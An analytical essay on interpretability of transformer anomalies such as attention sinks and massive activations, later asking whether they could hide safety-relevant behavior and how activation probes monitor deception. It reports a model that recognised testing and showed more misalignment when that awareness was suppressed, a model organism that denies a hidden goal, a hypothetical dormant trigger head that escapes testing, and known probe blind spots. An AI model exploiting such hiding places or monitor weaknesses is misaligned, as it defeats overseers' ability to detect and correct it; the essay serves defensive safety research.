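The history mostly supports the claim that nobody predicted the patterns. As Rizwan and colleagues recount, Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink while trying to make streaming text generation more efficient. Researchers found outlier dimensions while working on pruning and 8-bit arithmetic, and anomalous tokens during a clustering exercise. In early 2023, Conjecture listed GPT-2's outliers among its "surprising and unexplained findings". Researchers even used sinks before they explained them. Su and colleagues date the first wave of research, on exploiting sinks, to 2023, the wave on explaining them to 2024, and the wave on removing them to 2025.

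The attention sink is embarrassing for theorists because everyone who built a transformer already knew the facts behind it: softmax weights sum to one, and every later token can attend to the first. One can argue from these two facts that an idle head has to put its attention somewhere harmless, but Ran-Milo proved a version of this only in 2026, after others had observed the sink. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares AI models to snowflakes and economies, as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. That description fits what people knew about sinks in 2022 fairly well.

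However, researchers can come to understand something well after finding it by accident, as physicists did with X-rays. It is more worrying that other patterns may still be undetected. Most of the known ones were found because they worsened something engineers were already measuring, such as memory use or accuracy at low precision, and a pattern without such an effect could go unnoticed for much longer.

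### Progress on mechanism, function and origin

The claim that the explanations are partial or disputed was clearly true in early 2023, when most cells in the table below would have been empty or contained a guess.

| Pattern | Mechanism | Function | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | Mostly known for Llama and GPT-2, less so for Mistral | Switching heads off is well supported; other roles are disputed | Softmax and the causal mask explain much of it |
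| Massive activations | Mostly known for Llama and Qwen | They help create sinks; the benefit of such extreme values is unclear | Weight decay limits their size; the choice of channels is unexplained |
| Outlier dimensions | Partly known | Probably differs between models | Adam explains why they line up with single channels, at least in small models |
| Anomalous tokens | Known for the failure to repeat them, not for the specific replies | None, since they are faults | Mostly known: the training text hardly contained them |

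Researchers describe the literature as less settled than this, but their descriptions are poor evidence of how much anyone knows, because researchers have to justify a new paper by saying what earlier work lacks. In March 2026, Sun and colleagues called existing explanations of why attention sinks and massive activations coincide "largely descriptive". In November, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) dismissed an earlier explanation of sinks as "largely phenomenological".

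Agreement between teams is a better check, and different teams often do find the same things. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates the massive activations of GPT-2 in channels 138, 378 and 447, the same three that Ran-Milo and colleagues identified. It also reports three channels for Pythia, the same ones McClendon and colleagues found in Pythia 410M.

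The same paper shows that measurement can settle some disputes. The researchers had suspected that massive activations were a temporary overshoot, in which attention amplifies a signal for a few layers before damping it. They rejected the idea because their measure of this amplification never exceeded 16, while massive activations had values of around 3,000. The overshoot also acts across token positions, whereas massive activations stay in fixed channels.

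The order in which massive activations and sinks appear is also still disputed. In GPT-2, the largest activation jumps two layers before attention to the first token does. In Pythia it jumps one layer before, and in Llama both jump at the same layer. For some Qwen3 prompts, the sink came three layers before the extreme activation. So massive activations may cause sinks in some models, but not in all. Researchers also disagree about what sinks do. Rizwan and colleagues cite one study that treats the sink as a null position for inactive heads, and another that treats it as a place where the model stores information for later. The storage explanation could apply only to sinks later in the text, since the first token can't attend to later ones.

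### From conspicuous patterns to subtle ones

The argument depends most on the idea that if researchers took years to explain the largest numbers in a model, they must know even less about the small ones. One problem is that a pattern counts as an anomaly only if it had no explanation when researchers discovered it, so a list of anomalies leaves out everything they understood quickly. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they immediately found mechanisms for copying and for continuing sequences. Those mechanisms are much less conspicuous than an activation of 2,600, but researchers understood them years earlier.

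The patterns may also be poor evidence of how well models are understood. All four depend heavily on numerical or engineering choices, namely softmax, normalization, the Adam optimizer and the tokenizer. Sun and colleagues call the overlap between sinks and massive activations "largely an architectural artifact". Sinks form even on random sequences of tokens, so explaining them reveals little about how a model represents a concept or a plan. Researchers also didn't need to explain them before studying concepts. By 2025, Anthropic had traced how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, through a circuit that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin".

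A demanding test shows how different the two problems are. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI proposes that researchers explain when a feature is active, use the explanation to predict its values, and put those predictions into the model. If the explanation is good, the model should work as well as before. For massive activations, predicting the same value in every text is good enough, as the experiment with averages in Llama 2 7B showed, but this covers only four of the roughly 40,000 values in the layer. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised.

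The largest activations are therefore among the best explained parts of a language model, although the argument assumes the opposite. A skeptic can reply that a massive activation is about the easiest thing to explain, because it appears in the same channels of the same token in almost every text. If even the present partial account took several years, explaining a plan that involves many directions and changes with every prompt could take far longer. This version of the argument is stronger, but difficulty may not increase so predictably with complexity, and few people tried to explain sinks before 2024.

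The numerical patterns also make concepts harder to study, because both appear in the vectors that interpretability tools analyze. Delisle and Tan showed that massive activations can hide much of a sparse autoencoder's error. These activations, a side effect of normalization, can thus make researchers overestimate how much they understand about the rest of the model.

Direct measurements can support the conclusion that models are poorly understood without relying on the anomalies. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, researchers had found at most about 3% of them. The billion is only a guess, but Gao's figure of zero and the large errors of current sparse autoencoders also support the conclusion.

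### Explanations after the fact

All of the explanations in the table came after the patterns they explain, but several have since passed tests that they could have failed. Li and colleagues turned an ordinary token into a sink by blocking its attention to earlier tokens, and Land and Bartolo found faulty tokens in new models by inspecting the weights. These tests matter because someone who thinks models are poorly understood could accept the whole table and still object that it is easy to explain a pattern after seeing it.

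These successes concern known patterns in new conditions. It is hard to find a case where a theory of transformers predicted a new kind of pattern before anyone observed it. The closest may be Yona and colleagues' finding that some sequences without exact repetition confuse a model in the same way a repeated word does. Predictions within a single run are also limited. Yang and Song can detect signs of a sink two or three layers before it forms, but they say the geometry they measure is not "a complete description" of what determines the sink.

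The explanations also differ between models, and no single mechanism covers all attention sinks. The explanations may still be good, since an engineer can understand radios with different wiring through what their parts have to do. Sinks do seem more uniform in function than in mechanism, because a gate that can switch an attention head off removes most of them.

But because of these differences, researchers have to repeat some of the work for each model family, or even for each training run. Outsiders can do this only for models with public weights. Most of the detailed circuits come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so knowledge of the largest closed models is mostly extrapolated.

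Both complaints could be addressed with an easy test. When a developer publishes a new open model, researchers could write down forecasts based on its design, before anyone runs it, of whether the first token will be a sink without a BOS token, roughly which layer will write the massive activations, and how many tokens will have them. An account of sinks based on Llama would have failed this test on Mistral. A good record of forecasts on ten new models would answer the charge that researchers explain things only in hindsight much better than another analysis of Llama 2 would.

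### What counts as understanding

How limited current understanding looks also depends on what it is for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowledge of a model's mechanisms should help people predict its behavior or achieve practical goals. The paper has 29 authors from companies, universities and nonprofits, including Jessica Rumbelow, one of the discoverers of the " SolidGoldMagikarp" tokens. They conclude that the field still has "considerable distance to cover".

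By this standard, researchers can understand a model well for one purpose and badly for another. They know enough about outliers to train a model that works at 4 bits, and enough about sinks to keep a long conversation going with a small memory. That knowledge doesn't help them predict whether the model will follow an unusual instruction.

Amodei is mainly concerned with this second kind of ignorance. He calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". For example, nobody can say precisely why a model summarizing a financial document picks one word over another. A complete theory of attention sinks would do little to answer that question. Still, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic's goal is to detect most model problems by 2027.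 He worries that very powerful systems could arrive first.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott agree that models are opaque but doubt that analyzing their internal mechanisms can change that. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, the model itself could probably be much simpler. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie. They also list methods that disappointed, including saliency maps, which barely changed when researchers randomized parts of the network, and sparse autoencoders, which detected harmful intent less well than a simple baseline.

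The evidence from anomalies on this criticism is mixed. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that single components reveal little, since models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers. The super weight is a counterexample, because removing that single number ruins the model. Sinks also have a short explanation that holds up in large models. But a sink does nearly the same thing in every text, so a short explanation leaves out few rare cases. The sink explanation is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's reasoning can be explained briefly.

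The claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" seems too strong. In *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford replies that interpretability has led to better models. One of his examples is closely related to sinks: vision transformers improved when researchers added register tokens, extra tokens that take over the role background patches would otherwise play. The fix for repeated words in Llama 2 is also useful, and it came directly from knowing which hidden unit was responsible.

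### Complete or partial understanding

In late 2025, Gao and Google DeepMind's interpretability team disagreed in public about how much understanding to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It cited the persistent error of sparse autoencoders and the way models compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of removal experiments hard to interpret. The team now starts from a practical problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Its leader, Neel Nanda, has been more pessimistic about full reverse-engineering since mid-2024, according to his profile at the MATS research program.

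Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed a misalignment rate of 0%, but it had often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and they understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

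Google DeepMind's team also regrets judging sparse autoencoders by their reconstruction error for much of 2024, because nobody knew how useful a lower error was. Delisle and Tan's results strengthen this point by showing how much a low total error can hide.

Gao, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the aim of full understanding. He compares it to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning, particularly in future models that differ from current ones. As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits for tasks of similar difficulty. The one researchers found in 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, while the new one has about six channels and neurons. However, Gao's team trained new,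 sparse models to get this result, which he acknowledges makes the comparison with ordinary models harder.

The history of the anomalies partly supports both sides. Keeping four old tokens in memory fixed streaming models in 2023, before anyone knew how sinks form. But McClendon and colleagues warn that suppressing individual massive channels may not work for long, because a model can rebuild the sink on other channels. Gao expects this sort of failure from fixes made without understanding. It seems that practical projects discovered most of these patterns, while much of the explanation came from people who were simply curious. One reader of the pragmatic proposal objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

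In practice the two programs overlap. Google DeepMind's plan allows research driven by curiosity, as long as researchers later test their findings on a real task, and Gao also wants measurable progress. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is right about something important but misses something else.

The disagreement matters most when someone needs a guarantee. A commenter on Gao's post thinks no one can fully understand a model, because models inherit too much detail from the world for one person to hold. The commenter argues that unlimited time for each question wouldn't solve the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. Anthropic's researchers didn't need to show this to reveal the 8%, but they would need to show it to prove that a rate of 0% was real.

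## Whether unexplained mechanisms could hide safety-relevant behavior

Attention sinks and massive activations seem like natural places to search for hidden structure, because nobody designed them and many tools discard or mishandle them. "Hidden" can mean several things. A model could store information at a position that tools ignore. It could contain a computation that stays off until a rare input turns it on. Or its safety training could depend on a part that nobody has studied, and fail when someone changes that part.

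In each case, it matters whether the hiding is merely possible, researchers engineered it, or they observed it in a model that nobody had tampered with. None of the studies below found harmful behavior that had become hidden in one of these mechanisms without researchers engineering it. This is weak evidence that such hiding doesn't occur, because none of the studies was designed to look for it.

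### What a sink in a text can store

The causal mask prevents the first token's vector from storing information about later tokens, and if the first token is always BOS, its vector is the same in every conversation. Without a BOS token, the vector could still store which word came first, but that information mostly disappears. Shi and colleagues studied Qwen3 4B, which has no dedicated start token, and found that after the massive activation forms, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction in texts from different tasks.

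A constant vector could still contain something learned in training, such as a fixed bias toward some kind of output. But it can't make the model treat one input differently from another, and researchers only need to record it once to study it.

Periods and line breaks are harder to rule out, because they can attend to earlier tokens. Replacing Llama 2 7B's massive activations with their averages, including those at the first period or line break, did no harm. However, the experiment left the token's other 4,094 channels unchanged. Normalization makes the values in those channels very small, but a later matrix with large enough weights could still read them.

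Some evidence suggests that punctuation stores content. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 still answered questions well when the researchers zeroed almost every token in layers 7 to 11, as long as they kept the periods and question marks. This is partly unsurprising because late layers build the answer at the last position, and questions tend to end in a question mark. The result also didn't carry over well to other models. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but never both sufficient and necessary. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and function words from prompts lowered test scores, but the deletion also changes the prompt's meaning, so this is weaker evidence of storage.

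Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks in the middle of a text mark the tokens that attend to them. They show how this could work in a two-layer network that has to average the numbers after a separator, so that the sequence 9, 4, separator, 2, 6 gives 4.

1. Each number $x$ enters as the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large.
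2. A later number's attention score for the separator is $s$, so 2 and 6 attend almost only to the separator. The head then adds $(0, s)$ to their vectors. The 9 and the 4 can't see the separator, so their second entries stay small.
3. The second layer attends equally to all tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries.

The sink has given each number one bit of information: which side of the separator it is on. In the language model Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. Its outputs formed clusters according to which sink a token attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. This shows that such marks can survive for many layers, but it doesn't show that later layers use them.

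### Image models that store a summary in the background

Researchers have directly observed storage in image transformers, which have no causal mask. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2.4% of image patches in the largest DINOv2 model end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches mostly lie in uniform background and look much like their neighbors.

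To find out what the vectors contain, Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a single random patch from each image. The classifier identified types of car with 11% accuracy from ordinary patches and 85% from long-vector patches. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the figures were 66% and 69%. The long vectors had also lost local detail. A classifier could locate an ordinary patch in the image 42% of the time, but a long-vector patch only 23%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model detects redundant patches and reuses them to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with extra register tokens, the long-vector patches disappeared.

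Su and colleagues call background patches uninformative. That is true of the pixels, but the vectors the model later keeps at those positions evidently do carry information.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They counted the 2% of patches with the longest vectors as outliers and measured ImageNet accuracy. The last column is for the vector that normally represents the whole image. This vector is a special summary token in the first four models and an average over all patches in the other two.

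| Model | Ordinary patch | Long-vector patch | Whole-image vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP base | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3 medium | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2 small | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin small | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

The original finding holds in the first three models. DINOv2 small has no true outliers, so its small gap is expected. The pattern reverses in PVT-b2.

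The whole-image vector did better than the long-vector patches in every model. Adding the register tokens to a classifier that already had the summary token and the patch average changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. So these models stored information in an unexpected place, but apparently little of it was missing from the summary token.

Researchers can also trace and move this storage. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons creates the long vectors, and that researchers can add registers to a finished model without retraining it.

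*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Darcet and colleagues. Varma, Rufail and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 small and concluded that long-vector patches hold mostly texture, while registers hold concepts. Deleting the five most active register features lowered the similarity between the model's original and edited representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for features of the long-vector patches. But deleting the five least active register features lowered it by 47%, so the damage can't depend much on what the top features represent. The study also used a size of DINOv2 in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true outliers, so it is weak evidence about the patches that Darcet and colleagues described.

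### When images enter a language model

Many models that accept images pass the output of an image transformer to a language model. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, LLaVA 7B, and found two kinds of visual sink. Some sinks are inherited from the image transformer, which produces a few long-vector patches per image, and others form only inside the language model. On average, each inherited sink gets 1.13% of the attention and each sink of the other kind gets 1.27%, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. The two kinds have extreme values in different channels, and the inherited sinks have clear content. When Luo and colleagues had the language model translate single image tokens into words, the inherited sinks in pictures of cats mostly led to words about cats.

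The sinks that form inside the language model seem to contain almost no information about the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that their vectors have a similarity above 0.95 across different images. Two tokens can therefore look alike on an attention map even though only one describes the image. The paper disagrees with Luo and colleagues about the inherited sinks, however, and reports that the language model largely ignores them.

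What a position can store depends on what it can attend to. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) describes a model in which image tokens can attend to the whole image, while text tokens can attend only to what came before them. It suggests that the first image token can carry a summary of the image, since it can attend to the whole image and every text token can attend to it. *BOS Summary* created the same situation in ordinary models by letting the BOS token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer. In four models, average accuracy on four image benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so the models could use the stored content without being trained to. Attention to BOS also fell, which suggests that a token can't store much about the input and remain an equally strong attention sink.

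### A head that is off in every test

Some attention heads are active on code and dormant on prose, so a head could also be dormant on everything in a test set. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 texts, and one head gives the first token over 99% of its attention in all of them. But when a phrase that appears in none of those texts comes up, the head copies information that makes the model do something harmful. This would be a natural design, given Ran-Milo's theorem about heads with a strict on-off task.

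Most standard methods would miss this head. Deleting it doesn't change the test results, because it adds almost nothing on the test texts. A sparse autoencoder trained on those texts would have no feature for what the head writes. Its attention sink isn't a warning sign, since almost every head in Llama 3.1 8B has one, and a model with gated attention could switch the head off without one.

More testing helps only to a point. If the phrase occurs in a share $p$ of texts, a test with $N$ texts misses it with probability

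$$(1-p)^N$$

A test with 100,000 texts has about a 90% chance of missing a phrase that occurs in one text in a million. A training set of a billion texts would contain about a thousand examples of the phrase, which might be enough for a model to learn from. The calculation assumes that users send texts at random, so it doesn't account for someone who knows the phrase and sends it deliberately.

Training limits what such a head could do, because a token that gets almost no attention also gets almost no gradient through its value vector. If the phrase never occurred in training, nearly all of the head's attention went to the sink, so training barely shaped what the head does with other tokens. To learn a precise harmful function, the head would therefore probably need training examples containing the phrase, whether they were in the data by accident or because someone put them there.

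A model can develop a fault without training examples that demonstrate it. Anomalous tokens and long runs of a repeated word make models misbehave because training rarely or never covered them. These are observed cases of behavior that appears only on rare inputs. The repeated-word case is relevant to safety because it has made ChatGPT release memorized training data, although nothing suggests that the model had learned this as a strategy.

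Researchers could look for a dormant head without knowing the phrase that activates it. One way is to block the head from attending to the first token. Softmax then spreads the head's attention over the other tokens, and the head's output shows what kind of information it copies. This would not reveal the phrase, and the head would be copying from the wrong tokens.

Another way is to work out from the weights what would turn a mechanism on. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, did this for massive activations in 25 models that accept images. All of them inherited feed-forward blocks from a text-only model that can write massive activations. But image tokens triggered such a block in only ten of the models, and never did in the other fifteen in a test with 300 images each. To find the input that triggers a block most strongly, the researchers searched for the unit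 vector

$$t = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\; s\,\big(w\cdot h(u)\big)$$

Here $h(u)$ is the expanded vector inside the block for input $u$, $w$ is the row of weights that writes to the massive channel, and $s$ is the sign of the massive activation. In the ten models, the tokens that later had massive activations already pointed partly in this direction, and almost no other tokens did.

In nine of the ten models, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range was enough to flip these switches, creating or removing a massive activation. The models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts, so someone checking only the answers would usually miss the change. Ngnawé and colleagues also removed each image token's component along $t$ before the token reached the block. This eliminated massive activations on unaltered images in six of the ten models and left the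 outputs of eight models intact. So researchers can sometimes disable a switch without knowing every input that would flip it.

Finding the harmful head in the thought experiment would be much harder. Ngnawé and colleagues knew which channels to watch, while someone searching for a harmful head would have about a thousand heads to check in an 8-billion-parameter model and no known output to maximize. Finding a trigger direction from the weights also shows only what a block can do, not whether any real image or text will make it do so. In some of the models, image tokens passed through as many as fifteen blocks that could have written a massive activation but didn't, before reaching one that did.

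### Safety training that depends on sinks

*Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who controls a model's training can use attention sinks to let the model recover knowledge it has supposedly unlearned.

Sinks can also serve as a defense. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and even a small share of harmful examples can weaken its refusals. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, compared how strongly each head attends to the sink when the model processes a harmful answer and when it processes a refusal. If $\alpha_h$ is the average attention that other tokens give the sink in head $h$, the difference is

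$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answer}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

During fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\max(0,\,d_h)$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes every head to attend to the sink no more on harmful answers than on refusals.

In the standard test, each model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 900 math problems and 100 harmful examples. A classifier then labeled the model's answers to new malicious requests as safe or unsafe, and the harmful score is the share labeled unsafe.

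| Model | Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival defense | Surgery | Math accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Math accuracy, Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

The defense worked well in these tests and also reduced harmful answers on two benchmarks with other kinds of requests. But its success depends on the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 500 instead of 300, the harmful score of Qwen2.5 rose to 22.2%.

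Liu and colleagues conclude that heads with a positive $d_h$ play a causal role in learning harmful behavior, but their evidence is weak. As the share of harmful examples rose from zero to half, the number of such heads under one rival defense rose only from 553 to 580. They also switched off heads in finished models, but they report in one passage that disabling those with a positive $d_h$ makes the model more harmful, and in another that it makes the model less harmful.

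The reason the penalty works is also unclear. After training with it, heads attend more to the sink on refusals than on harmful answers. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that heads retain information about refusing. But the sink is usually the first token, which can't carry such information, and under the no-op account these heads would be doing less during refusals. The penalty also gives the model a steady supply of harmful answers and refusals to compare. A control that penalized some other property of the heads, computed from the same texts, would show whether the sinks matter.

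Surgery shows that researchers can use sinks to protect refusals, but not that refusals normally depend on sinks. One could test that by training two chat models in the same way, one with ordinary attention and one with gated attention, and comparing how easily harmful fine-tuning weakens each model's refusals.

### Large values and robustness to attack

If massive activations help a model resist manipulated inputs, removing them to save memory could unintentionally weaken that resistance. The main evidence for this connection comes from Fahradyan and colleagues, who zeroed the largest activations and measured how often a prediction stayed the same under attack, whether or not it was correct.

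| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unchanged under attack before | Unchanged under attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | 71.9% | 59.4% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Small GPT | 63.5% | 26.0% | 59.4% | 2.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 41.2% | 21.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random activations changed little. In all three models, resistance to attack fell by a larger proportion than accuracy did, so the damage may not be purely general. But severe general damage could also make a model's predictions easier to change, so replacing the values with their averages would again be a better test than zeroing.

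In the GPT and Pythia models, the large values occur at every token, so they resemble outlier dimensions more than the massive activations of Llama 2. Fahradyan and colleagues leave open whether models like Llama 2 show the same connection. Their attacks make tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text, whereas people trying to get around a model's refusals usually rewrite the text. Nobody has shown that a model trained without outliers is easier to attack in either way. Researchers could test this by running the same attacks on the outlier-free models that now exist and on ordinary models of the same size.

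### Where a search should start

Safety-relevant behavior would probably be easier to hide in ordinary channels than in the most conspicuous patterns. A massive activation at the first token hardly varies, and a single intervention can replace it. Ordinary channels can carry far more information, and current sparse autoencoders leave much of their variation unexplained. There is also no particular reason to expect a harmful computation that training produced by accident to use an attention sink.

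The tokens that interpretability tools discard are worth checking first because checking them takes little work. Some developers of sparse autoencoders leave out the tokens with the longest activation vectors. In a text model with a BOS token, this mostly removes a vector that is the same for every input, but in DINOv2 it would remove the patches that summarize the image. Training a simple classifier on the discarded tokens would show which is true of a given model.

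A stronger test would start with a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in certain situations. They could run it on matched prompts, one that triggers the behavior and one that doesn't, and swap only the vectors at attention sinks and punctuation marks between the two runs. If the behavior moved with those vectors, they would carry information that triggers it; otherwise, at least for that behavior, the model would be storing that information at other tokens.

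## Whether monitors that read activations can rely on partial understanding

A developer who can't search a whole model for harmful behavior can still watch for signs of it while the model runs. A second language model can read what the first one writes, or an activation monitor can read the first model's internal vectors, called activations. The activation monitor takes far less computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Companies already use such monitors, although nobody can fully explain the activations they read.

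### From labeled examples to an alarm

The core of the monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers pick a layer near the middle of the model and decide which token positions to read. They run the model on texts that people have labeled as harmful or harmless, and record the vector $h_j$ at each position. The simplest probe gives a text of $n$ tokens the score

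$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j + b$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that harmful texts score higher than harmless ones. The monitor raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare. On short prompts, the probe they selected missed 8.6% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, then in a million short prompts the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real.

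A probe like this works better as a first filter than for making final decisions. The DeepMind team also sent the roughly 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

An activation monitor relies on four assumptions:

- The property is readable at the chosen layer and tokens.
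- The labeled examples resemble what the monitor will encounter in use.
- The tokens the probe skips don't matter.
- Whatever nobody can explain in the activations is irrelevant to the behavior.

### Reading a lie from the last few tokens

The best recent evidence that deception can be read from a model's activations comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at FAR.AI trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Because it is hard to know what a model believes, they used 163,016 training transcripts in which the context usually makes this clear. Half contain a falsehood, typically a statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a tool call.

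They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The monitor's score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. Subtracting removes whatever the context adds to both. For a linear probe, it would also cancel the contribution of an outlier dimension, as long as that dimension has the same value under both answers.

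Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best probe reached 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of agent tasks, while the best language models that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The harmless steps included those that an agent took before it began its side task, so a probe that detected only the secret instructions would have raised many false alarms.

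The choice of layers and tokens made a large difference in some models. In Kimi K3, probes that combined several layers and tokens reached 98%, compared with 89% for a set of linear probes that each read one layer at the last token. All probes did much worse on the smallest model of each family.

Even with these scores, false alarms are a practical problem. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless steps, an honest agent that takes 30 steps has a 26% chance of triggering at least one alarm, if the errors are independent. The threshold was also set using the test data, so false alarms could be more common in deployment.

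A second set of tests used model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. One steers business customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and denies doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With users of the free version, for whom the model behaves normally, the probe caught only 2% of denials, no better than flagging texts at random.

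Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has a hidden goal when it plays its role for free users. Its denial would then not be a lie by their definition, and the probe should not flag it. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would learn nothing about the hidden goal. The same limit applies to a dormant attention head, because a monitor can't read a computation that isn't happening.

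It is also unclear how much the probe gained from reading internal vectors in these tests. Its median AUROC across the eight model organisms was 90.8%, compared with 91.3% for a baseline that used only the probabilities the model assigned to admitting or denying the lie.

### Short training texts and long prompts

Google's tests show that a monitor can fail badly when it is used on texts unlike its training examples. The developers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including texts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares the simple averaging probe with the probe they selected and with a language model that reads the prompt.

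| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
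| Missed attacks, automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a short harmful request barely changes the average. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, and each of the 900,000 tokens of surrounding code scores −1. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 for the code alone.

Taking the highest-scoring token instead avoids the dilution, but lets a single harmless token raise a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. One probe that used maximums flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training a probe directly on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

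This failure was predictable from the probe's formula and had nothing to do with unexplained mechanisms inside Gemini. Anomalous tokens and repeated words are more relevant here, because they put a model into states that a training set of ordinary text hardly covers. Developers could test the monitor on harmless examples of both and check that its scores stay stable.

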